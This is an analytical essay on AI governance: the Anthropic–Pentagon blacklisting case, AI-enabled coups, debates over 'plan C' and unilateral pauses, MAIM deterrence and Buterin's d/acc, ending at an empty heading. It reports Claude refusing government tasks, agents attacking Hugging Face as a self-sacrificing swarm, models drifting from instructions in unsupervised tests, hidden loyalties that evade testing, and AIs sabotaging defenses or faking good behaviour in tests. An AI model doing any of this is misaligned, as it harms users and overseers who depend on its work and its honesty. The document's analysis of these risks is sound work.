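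Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit appeals court was instead concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing operation abroad.

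Lin had taken a milder view of similar incidents. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation started with an Anthropic executive's comment to another supplier. Scientific American notes that Anthropic denied the contact was meant to express disapproval of any specific operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

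The law the appeals court applied defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read these words as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is understandable because, under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly states its terms and can enforce them may fall into the same category as a spy.

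The majority still has a point, because soldiers are in danger if their software stops working, whatever the reason. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But these concerns apply equally to the models replacing Claude, so the majority's argument would count against them too.

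On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic could do business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian operations, but Claude remained barred from the Pentagon's own work. Neither court had decided whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal.

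### Elected officials and private suppliers

The government's objection is serious. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and a country whose weapons depend on a company's approval has given that company some control over its defense. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be absurd during a missile attack. A company that can forbid domestic surveillance could also later forbid helping a particular ally.

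Anthropic replied that it was asking only to exclude two broad uses, openly listed in the contract, and not to approve operations. Companies routinely decline to sell products for purposes they consider unsafe, and the customer can buy elsewhere. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the department could choose any AI vendor, but objected to the penalties, which went far beyond switching vendors.

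The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier whose terms it could accept, and it could have found one by just ending the contract. Trying to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor seems much harder to defend. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies will have noticed. But a private contract is a poor way to decide how far a government may watch its citizens. Congress could set those limits for all suppliers at once, and Anthropic's case rests on the fact that it hasn't done so.

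### Seizing power without needing people

Mass surveillance becomes more dangerous if a government also needs fewer people to carry out its orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without broad support. Until now, anyone taking over a country has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and either could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials, a coup would no longer depend on their cooperation.

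The same applies to surveillance. A program with 680,000 analysts would be almost impossible to keep secret, because any of them might object and tell a journalist. In 2013, a single contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A model doing the same work would need only a handful of operators, whom a leader could choose for their loyalty.

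Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup:

| Route | How it could work | What happened in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | A head of state has military AI built to obey him personally | The Pentagon asked for a model that its staff could use for any lawful purpose |
| Hidden loyalties | An insider or hacker secretly trains a model to serve someone, and it behaves normally in tests | Michael's memo warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", but the government produced no evidence of any |
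| Exclusive access | A few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's | Several companies supplied the Pentagon, and Anthropic sold Claude to the public |

The dispute comes closest to the first route, but a model that serves a department within the law is very different from one that serves one man. That difference depends on who decides what is lawful, and within the executive branch this is mostly done by lawyers who work for officials the president appoints. If a president replaced the lawyers who disagreed with him, a model that accepted any use the lawyers approved would do what he wanted, while a human analyst might refuse.

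AI models could have hidden loyalties, so the Pentagon's distrust of suppliers deserves to be taken more seriously than its evidence against Anthropic alone would justify. The department tests each model before using it, but those tests might miss a loyalty designed to appear only in rare circumstances. A military that relied on AI for weapons and planning would have to trust whoever had trained it. The risk applies to every developer, which is a reason for independent audits and a variety of suppliers. Blacklisting the company that publicly criticized the government does little to reduce it.

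The dispute provides the least evidence about exclusive access. In June the government showed that it can decide who gets the most capable models when it ordered foreigners cut off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it gave up that power within three weeks. Nothing suggests that anyone involved in these events was planning a coup.

### Would any limit hold?

Anthropic kept its contract terms under severe pressure, so the Pentagon moved its work to other companies in about six months. A contract restrains only the customer who signs it. To stop a prohibited use altogether, every capable supplier would have to insist on the same terms, because one that didn't could win the business. Contracts are also hard to police on classified networks. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation.

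A limit trained into the model would apply even when the supplier can't monitor how the model is used. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train AI systems, including those used by the military, to refuse to help with coups. A model might well refuse to list the president's critics, but an official could divide the job into harmless pieces, much as an attacker might split an order for synthetic DNA. A request to summarize one person's travel records could look the same to the model whether it was part of a lawful counterintelligence case or the first of 340 million requests. A model that refused every such request would be useless for legitimate intelligence work.

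The appeals court's ruling also makes technical limits riskier for suppliers. In Henderson's reading, the majority treats a contractor as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A restriction built into the model can stop a military operation, which a written restriction alone can't do. So the more effective a limit is, the more easily the government can use it as a reason to exclude the supplier. Companies that want defense contracts may decide not to build such limits.

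A statute would bind every supplier and agency, and officials could not avoid it by switching vendors. But a secret program can still go beyond what the law allows. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, but by then the program had been running for more than a decade. In 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance program because the people suing could not prove that the government had likely intercepted their communications.

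Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a warrant for purchased data and a permanent record of every search an AI system makes about Americans. Inspectors from outside the agency would need access to that record and the power to report their findings to Congress and the courts. They would have to look for abuses themselves, because a program run mostly by AI has few employees who could report them.

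## Building dangerous AI first in order to defend against it

Anthropic refused to sell Claude to the Pentagon for two uses, but it keeps building more powerful models. A common justification is that somebody less careful would otherwise build them first, and that a careful developer can use its head start to make AI safer. Project Glasswing applied this idea to software flaws. Some people would also apply it to superintelligence, where the developer would have a system that might kill everyone if the safety work failed.

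### Stopping alone or using the lead

Scott Alexander, a blogger and coauthor of the AI 2027 scenario, defended a version of this idea in *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that a company or country worried about AI must stop developing it whatever its rivals do, and that worried employees of AI companies should quit.

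Alexander's own first choice, plan A, is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or governments would find ways to extend the pause indefinitely. Plan C is his backup if governments don't agree to a pause in time:

1. The companies that take misalignment seriously pause together while they are still ahead of the rest.
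2. They "burn the lead", spending that time on alignment research with the help of AI that is just short of superintelligent.
3. At the last moment before a less careful rival catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

Alexander calls plan C dangerous but can't think of a much better one if the AI race continues. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for something like plan C. The public's reaction to ChatGPT then made a pause look more achievable, and he thinks the movement has since overcorrected. If the careful companies closed and their safety researchers quit, the race might continue with only careless companies.

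The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this, but in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) he accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival may depend on how well the backup plan goes.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin's reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026), compares plan C with the openly nationalist view that America should dominate AI. He calls Alexander's version far more thoughtful but says that in practice both amount to the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

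Buterin's main argument borrows an old distinction of Alexander's. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin classes racing for a lead as symmetric. Each company and each country can sincerely believe that it is the careful one. If they all act on that belief, the race speeds up, and the most careful has no particular advantage. He proposes a different rule: act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way.

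Buterin's summary of plan C is harsher than Alexander's text. Buterin describes the careful companies as first racing to widen their lead, while Alexander's plan starts with a pause. But Alexander says plan C works better the further ahead those companies are, which gives them a reason to race until the pause begins.

Alexander answered that he too would rather have an agreement, and he accepted that the careful companies might fail to reach one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander wants countries to avoid war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs.

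Pace compares building dangerous AI for defense to a case where drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. He asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. He also imagines working at a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competitor's.

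The two sets of comparisons differ on how dangerous the careful side's weapon is to everyone else. Ukraine's artillery can't wipe out humanity by accident, while a misaligned superintelligence might, whoever built it. On the other hand, Pace's Mexican government can arrest both groups, whereas Alexander is planning for a world in which nobody can stop both AI companies. In that world, it matters a great deal how much safer the careful one is.

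### How much safer the careful company has to be

Some invented numbers illustrate what this disagreement depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if there is a global pause. Suppose also that a pause happens only if the careful company stops and its example persuades governments to act. If it stops and nobody follows, the careless company builds superintelligence first.

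| Chance of catastrophe if the careful company builds it | Stopping is safer if the chance that it brings a pause is above |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 45% | 12.5% |

If the careful company can cut the risk from 50% to 30%, it should keep going unless stopping has at least an even chance of causing a pause. If it can only cut the risk to 45%, a one-in-eight chance of a pause is enough to justify stopping. So the argument for plan C gets much weaker if the lead is short or the company uses it badly. The calculation also leaves out any harm the company does by speeding up the race or abusing its position.

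### Would others build it anyway?

If Anthropic closed in 2026, other companies would almost certainly continue working toward superintelligence, so the danger would remain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking within weeks of the Glasswing announcement, and Chinese companies are working on similar systems.

But if one company stopped, the other companies might continue more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Each company may also be racing mainly because it expects the others to. If three companies would each stop only if the other two did, each can truthfully say that the others will build dangerous AI anyway, even though all three would prefer to stop.

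One company could find out whether others would follow by pausing first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the others didn't pause too, it would resume training. Irving objects that Alexander attacks only the crudest form of unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits this only late in his essay.

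Irving doubts that Alexander's preferred option, a pause among careful companies, would be easier than one company pausing alone, even though nobody would have to go first. A company that promised to pause if others did would later have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether they had, and companies rarely act on that kind of evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects.

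Irving's pause would use up some of the lead, which is a serious drawback if the lead is short. But the staff would do alignment research during the pause, which is what plan C reserves the lead for anyway. The main difference is that they would do it earlier, with weaker AI to help them.

### How long a lead lasts

Alexander's examples are a six-month lead held by one company and a two-month lead shared by two. Both may be optimistic. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is already following something close to plan C and will probably have less than a month of lead time to use.

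A lead can also shrink once the leader stops advancing. A follower can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff or use the leader's public models to speed up its own research. If these let it make the same progress three times as fast as the leader did, a six-month lead would last two months. If the follower steals the leader's model, the lead ends immediately.

The leader also won't know exactly how long it can wait before releasing its AI. If it thinks the nearest careless company is between one and six months behind, it has to be ready to release after one month, so it may never finish research projects that need four months.

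### Whether the company would spend the lead on safety

Even a company with a comfortable lead has strong reasons not to use it for a long pause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to go public and has boasted of a $30 trillion market. Shareholders would lose a lot if the company paused for long when its AI was most valuable. The company could also tell itself that one more round of training would make the AI better at alignment research.

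Anthropic's record is mixed. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and Amodei says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. But when it had two versions of Mythos 5, it released the one that employees found more usable, and later called that choice a mistake. The pressure it faced then was mild compared with what a company would face when it was close to building superintelligence.

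Alexander offers plan C only as a backup, so a company following it should be working hard for a global pause in the meantime. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (writing as So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether it is ever moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he says anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He criticizes Amodei for changing the subject in September when an interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans.

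In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He described Anthropic's "race to the top" as showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers leads other companies to adopt them. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. So Amodei accepts neither of Alexander's plans as stated, though he wants companies and governments to slow down.

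### Getting help from an AI that nobody fully trusts

Alexander wants to wait until the last moment to use up the lead because the most advanced AI would be the most useful for alignment research. If it let each researcher do ten times as much, researchers might get as much done in one month then as in ten months today.

The real gain would probably be smaller because people have to check the work. Suppose people spend half of the time in alignment research reviewing results and deciding what to trust, and AI speeds up only the other half. A tenfold speedup of that half would make the whole process about 1.8 times as fast, so one month at the brink would be worth less than two ordinary months. Researchers could let the AI do more of the checking, but then they would be relying on the system they were trying to show was reliable.

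People can still use an AI they don't trust to look for bugs, design tests or write proofs that a separate program can verify. An argument that a new training method will produce an honest superintelligence is much harder to check. When AISI replayed the open-source attack, all 15 kinds of invalid argument that AISI listed favored going ahead. If an AI doing research had the same tendency, its mistakes might all favor concluding that its successor was safe to release.

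There is also a good argument for careful companies to use their lead sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, companies could do a lot of the work now, when a mistake would be less likely to be fatal, rather than wait until they are close to building dangerous AI.

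### Rivals and the leader's power

Plan C also works better if rivals don't speed up in response to the leader, but a pause for safety could make them do so. If a company announced that it was pausing to align a nearly superintelligent AI, every competitor would learn that such an AI was possible and that the leader had stopped advancing. Investors and governments might then give those competitors far more money and computing power. Keeping the pause secret would avoid some of this, but then outsiders couldn't verify it.

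EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's concern that plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused companies themselves. Each would have to believe that the others weren't secretly training during the pause, and a company that cheated could end up in control of the first superintelligence.

That control is the most troubling part of the plan. A company that releases a superintelligence only weeks before its rivals have their own must do something about them. CA23 argues that Anthropic would gamble on a "pivotal act", usually understood as a single drastic action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. A company able to do that could probably also overrule governments, and it would have to decide alone and in a hurry whether to act.

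People who consider themselves careful aren't necessarily safer to trust with such power. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively and even challenge the US government. Its dispute with the Pentagon partly supports him, but the company also gave up business to prevent an abuse of power. None of this is strong evidence of how its leaders would behave if nobody could stop them.

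Buterin would rather spread defensive capability widely so that safety doesn't depend on one laboratory's good behavior. Alexander could reply that every alternative also puts power in someone's hands, and that a careless company would be worse. That is fair if the careful company's advantage is large, but few outsiders can measure it.

### When the leader is a country

Governments make a similar argument about their rivals. In January Semafor summarized Amodei's view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing frontier chips, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" at such a critical time. Chip factories take years to build, so a lead in chips may last longer than one company's lead over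 another.

By September, Amodei had come to think that AI companies needed to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face as a group, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

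Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach mutually verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.

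He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide it while the United States keeps its lead. This is difficult unless China slows down too, because otherwise the United States can't delay its progress by more than the length of its lead before China catches up. Suppose the United States is one year ahead. If it stops completely, China catches up after a year. If it halves its speed, China catches up after two years, but the United States makes a year's progress in that time, so the slowdown still adds only one year.

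To gain two years, the United States would therefore need a two-year lead that it was willing to lose entirely, or some way to slow China. Amodei favors both talks with China and continued controls on chip exports. The controls might preserve enough of a lead to make a slowdown possible. But they might also convince Chinese leaders that the talks are meant to keep China behind, which would give those leaders less reason to agree.

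Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the AI industry should police itself and whether the head of the leading company should decide how fast everyone develops AI. A limit on progress could protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. That objection applies less to laws with independent inspectors, which Amodei also supports, than to an agreement among companies.

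Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a very different approach in the AI strategy memo he issued on January 9, 2026, which also contained his order about "lawful" uses. The memo told the military to become an "AI-first" force and to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. It said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. That may be reasonable for software that schedules repairs, but the memo stated it as a general principle. Unlike Plan C, the memo includes no point at which the leader stops to work on safety, and America's rivals are most likely to read this version of the argument.

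### Why missile shields alarm rivals

Strategists have long used missile defense as the standard example of a defensive system that frightens the other side. Nuclear rivals deter each other by being able to retaliate, and missile defense can remove that ability, even though it cannot destroy a city and its owner may want only to survive an attack.

A missile shield can be far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits to be attacked. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds 300 interceptors that each stop one warhead. If the other country launches all its warheads, 700 get through, so the shield hardly helps. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can retaliate with only 200, and the interceptors stop them all.

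When a country builds missile defenses, its rival has good reason to respond by building more warheads, or by launching sooner in a crisis. During the Cold War, the United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to American defenses.

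A lead in AI could produce the same security dilemma. An AI that stopped every cyberattack on its owner would let the owner attack others with less fear of reprisal. In some ways the problem would be worse than with missiles, since the same AI could also attack. Satellites can photograph radars and missile bases, which take years to build, but they can't show how capable an unreleased model is, so a rival might assume the worst. If AI helps to build better AI, the rival might also fear that the gap would soon become too wide to close, and decide to act at once.

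But AI defenses are often easier to share than missile defenses. When Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him. A software patch protects Chinese and American computers alike as soon as their owners install it, and nobody has to trust the giver's future intentions. China and the United States would also both suffer if a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, which gives them a common interest in limits. Cold War rivals lacked that interest when they negotiated over interceptors, because a missile shield couldn't endanger its owner in that way.

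### Deterrence by sabotage

If one country's bid for superintelligence threatens all the others, they might try to stop it by force. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of force to deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

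The argument starts with a country that sees a rival trying to reach superintelligence first. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and everyone may die. Because both outcomes are terrible for the country watching, it has a strong reason to sabotage the project. It could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and finally bomb data centers or their power supplies. A leading country that expected this sabotage would have little reason to try to build superintelligence.

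*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already exists to some extent, because large data centers are hard to protect. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that countries explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities and find ways to reassure one another about their AI projects. It also recommends keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

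The main objection is that nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but training a superintelligence may look much like training a commercial model. A country that acts too early could start a war over a product that was never a threat, but if it waits too long, it won't get another chance to stop the project. Sabotage may also only briefly delay a project that has backup copies and other data centers, and the victim might retaliate against ordinary targets.

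Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require an exact threshold, because a government that isn't sure what would provoke an attack may be more cautious. Spies could also look for clearer signs, such as a project in which AI does nearly all the research and improves itself very quickly. This reply is reasonable if progress comes in large, visible jumps. But Amodei says self-improvement is already starting across the industry, and a rival watching a gradual change might never see a clear moment to act.

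MAIM also makes plan C harder to carry out. A company that used its lead to slow down and work on safety would hold the most dangerous AI in the world while its competitors caught up. A foreign government would see this as the best time to steal the AI or destroy the data center that runs it. The company could invite foreign inspectors to confirm that it was working on safety, but the inspectors might also learn enough to help their own country.

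*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses mutual vulnerability differently. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries then deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat of destruction supports an agreement instead of replacing one, and nobody has a secret lead worth attacking. This approach would require the leaders to give up the advantage that both plan C and the Pentagon's memo treat as essential.

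### What would show that a lead had become safety

A company that claimed to be using its lead to pause and work on alignment could prove part of that fairly easily. Outside evaluators with access to its records could confirm when it had stopped training more capable models, and how much computing power and how many staff it had moved to alignment. If it used 5% of its computing power for alignment before the pause and 60% during it, it would have made a substantial shift. If the figure stayed at 5% while the company trained its next model, it would not have paused. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have this kind of access.

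More work on safety doesn't necessarily produce a safer AI, so the company would also need to say beforehand which results would justify release and which would make it stop. Outsiders should then run tests that the company's researchers haven't seen. Mythos 5.1's better record of staying within boundaries is an improvement on a known fault, but it would be stronger evidence if a new model also behaved well in a kind of situation nobody anticipated during training. Even that might not be enough for a superintelligence, because a capable system could recognize a test and behave well until its release.

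The case for a careful company building dangerous AI first is also stronger if its competitors get its alignment methods. If the company aligns its own AI but keeps the technique secret, everyone is still exposed to the next company's AI, unless the first company plans to suppress the next one by force. Publishing the technique would help even if the company later lost its lead.

Glasswing is the closest thing to a trial so far. Anthropic had a lead in one narrow capability and used part of it for defense, but people couldn't repair flaws nearly as fast as the model found them. Anyone relying on plan C should expect a similar delay between having an AI that proposes alignment methods and knowing which ones work, and ask whether the lead is long enough to cover it.

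## Buterin's program for decentralized defense

Under Plan C, everyone has to trust the leading company to be careful, but Vitalik Buterin wants defenses that would work even if it isn't. His program, d/acc, is a form of defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Buterin adds that the defenses must be decentralized and democratic, so that nobody can easily turn them on the people they protect.

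### From a reply to a program

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress of nearly every kind. Buterin replied a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that delay is harmful, since the benefits of a century of better food, sanitation and medicine had outweighed even the deaths of two world wars. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that AI needs unusual care because it is a new kind of mind that might overtake humans or wipe them out. He called his program d/acc. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that society should speed up some technologies relative to others.

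That same month, OpenAI's board had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, without properly explaining why, and the staff had sided with Altman. Buterin took this as a warning about plans that give a small group enormous power and hope it acts wisely. He also ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by a single group with a ten-year head start. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them. People who answer polls by a founder of Ethereum probably distrust central power more than most, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

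Buterin links defense to democracy because people who can protect themselves don't have to submit to a protector. His favorite example is Switzerland, where mountains helped a loose union of self-governing cantons survive among much stronger neighbors. However, mountains protect whoever holds them, and Afghanistan's have helped warlords and the Taliban at least as much as they have helped democracy.

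A follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), added policies for slowing dangerous AI. In July 2025, Buterin applied the program to an AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027*. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a related idea, "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

### Four fields of defense

Physical defense deals with atoms on a large scale, and biological defense deals with them on a microscopic scale. Cyber and information defense both deal with bits, and Buterin separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who breaks into a digital wallet is an attacker, which is a matter for cyber defense, but people disagree bitterly about which political posts are misleading, which is a matter for information defense.

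| Field | Threats | Defenses Buterin favors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essential goods |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, quick tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Secure chips, programs isolated from one another, mathematically verified code |
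| Information | Scams, propaganda, manipulation by AI | Community Notes, prediction markets, AI assistants loyal to their users |

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum find the correction helpful. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices show how likely the bettors think each event is.

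Buterin supports biological defense through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. Balvi pays for research on ultraviolet lamps, air quality, masks, tests and vaccines, and requires everything it funds to be open source.

### A pandemic in 2042

*d/acc* illustrates the program with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media caught the last two potential pandemics early, but this time a prediction market gives a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect the virus from a single breath or 15 minutes of indoor air. Open instructions for a vaccine should follow within weeks, and any modern medical facility will have the equipment to make it. Someone with an immune condition uses an AI assistant on their own device that recommends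 only the safest restaurants.

Two months later, the outbreak that could have been five times worse than Covid is over, even though only about 60% of people followed the basic advice to put on a mask if the tester beeped and stay home if they tested positive.

To see how 60% could be enough, take an invented example in which each case would normally infect ten other people and filtered air cuts that to 2.5. If 60% of infected people then isolate before they infect anyone, the average falls to one and the outbreak stops growing. Without the filters, 90% would have to isolate. With the filters but only 40% isolating, each case would infect an average of 1.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing. The filters wouldn't end the outbreak by themselves, but they could make voluntary isolation enough to end it.

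The restaurant advice depends on readings from thousands of people, which could easily become a record of who is ill and where they go. Buterin would prevent this with two techniques. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove that a reading comes from a genuine tester without revealing whose it is. Differential privacy adds random noise to the readings, which makes each one uninformative by itself but keeps the total useful.

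In one simple version of differential privacy, a million people each flip a coin before reporting whether they are infected. Those who get heads tell the truth, and the rest flip again and say yes or no at random, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true. A health agency can still estimate the total. If 20,000 people are infected, about 260,000 will say yes. About 250,000 would say yes even if nobody were infected, so the agency can subtract them and double the remaining 10,000 to get 20,000. The estimate is usually within 1,000 or so of the true number.

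### Why Buterin doesn't trust the center

Buterin argues that central control, which some people accept for the sake of safety, may itself be the source of danger. His main example is Covid. He writes that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and that forced distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that could last for decades.

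The second of these examples is the most convincing. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, but the organization did tell the public in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne, and much of the world relied on its advice. But central governments also paid for vaccines and ordered huge quantities before anyone knew whether they would work. A decentralized system would have needed another way to take that risk.

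OpenAI has used the term "defensive acceleration" differently, to mean giving vetted defenders access to closed models such as GPT-Rosalind. Both versions try to help defenders more than attackers. Under OpenAI's version, the company can withdraw the model, which helps against misuse. But one mistaken decision or government order can also cut off every honest user at once, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Under Buterin's version, a clinic in Kenya could keep using its air testers and vaccine instructions whatever an AI company or the US government decided, but nobody could take them back from someone who misused them.

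### Tools instead of agents

An air filter has no goals, so it can't pursue the wrong ones, and nobody can hijack it with a message hidden in an email. Software can share some of this safety if its developers prove mathematically that it meets its specification. A small, separate program can check the proof, so it matters much less whether the AI that wrote the code was trustworthy. Buterin admits that some flaws would remain, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. A proof could show that a firewall blocks every address on a list, but not that the list is correct.

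Where a defense does need AI, Buterin wants tools that respond constantly to a person, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", instead of agents that act alone for long periods. The break-ins during cybersecurity tests support this preference, since the models drifted furthest from their instructions during long runs without supervision. But, as with Cyber Shield, waiting for human approval can be dangerous when an attack moves quickly.

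Buterin knows that competition will work against his program. In 2023 he wrote that societies that let AI take charge would outperform those that insist on human control, and that superintelligent AI obeying ordinary humans would be unstable. His long-term answer is to merge humans with AI, starting with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps ending with people uploading their minds. Even if that is possible, it won't help with near-term decisions, such as a hospital's choice of security product in 2027.

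The AIs that design these defenses could also sabotage them, as one of Buterin's critics pointed out. In the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Tom Davidson, who cowrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggested a test. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already neglect things that outside experts would recommend, and people don't conclude that the companies are evil, so an AI's omissions might seem innocent too.

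Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive about what an AI leaves out, but less so about defenses that people can test directly. Engineers can release harmless particles in a room and measure how many a filter removes, whoever designed it. Testing whether an AI assistant will stay loyal to its user for years would be much harder.

### Many defenders instead of one

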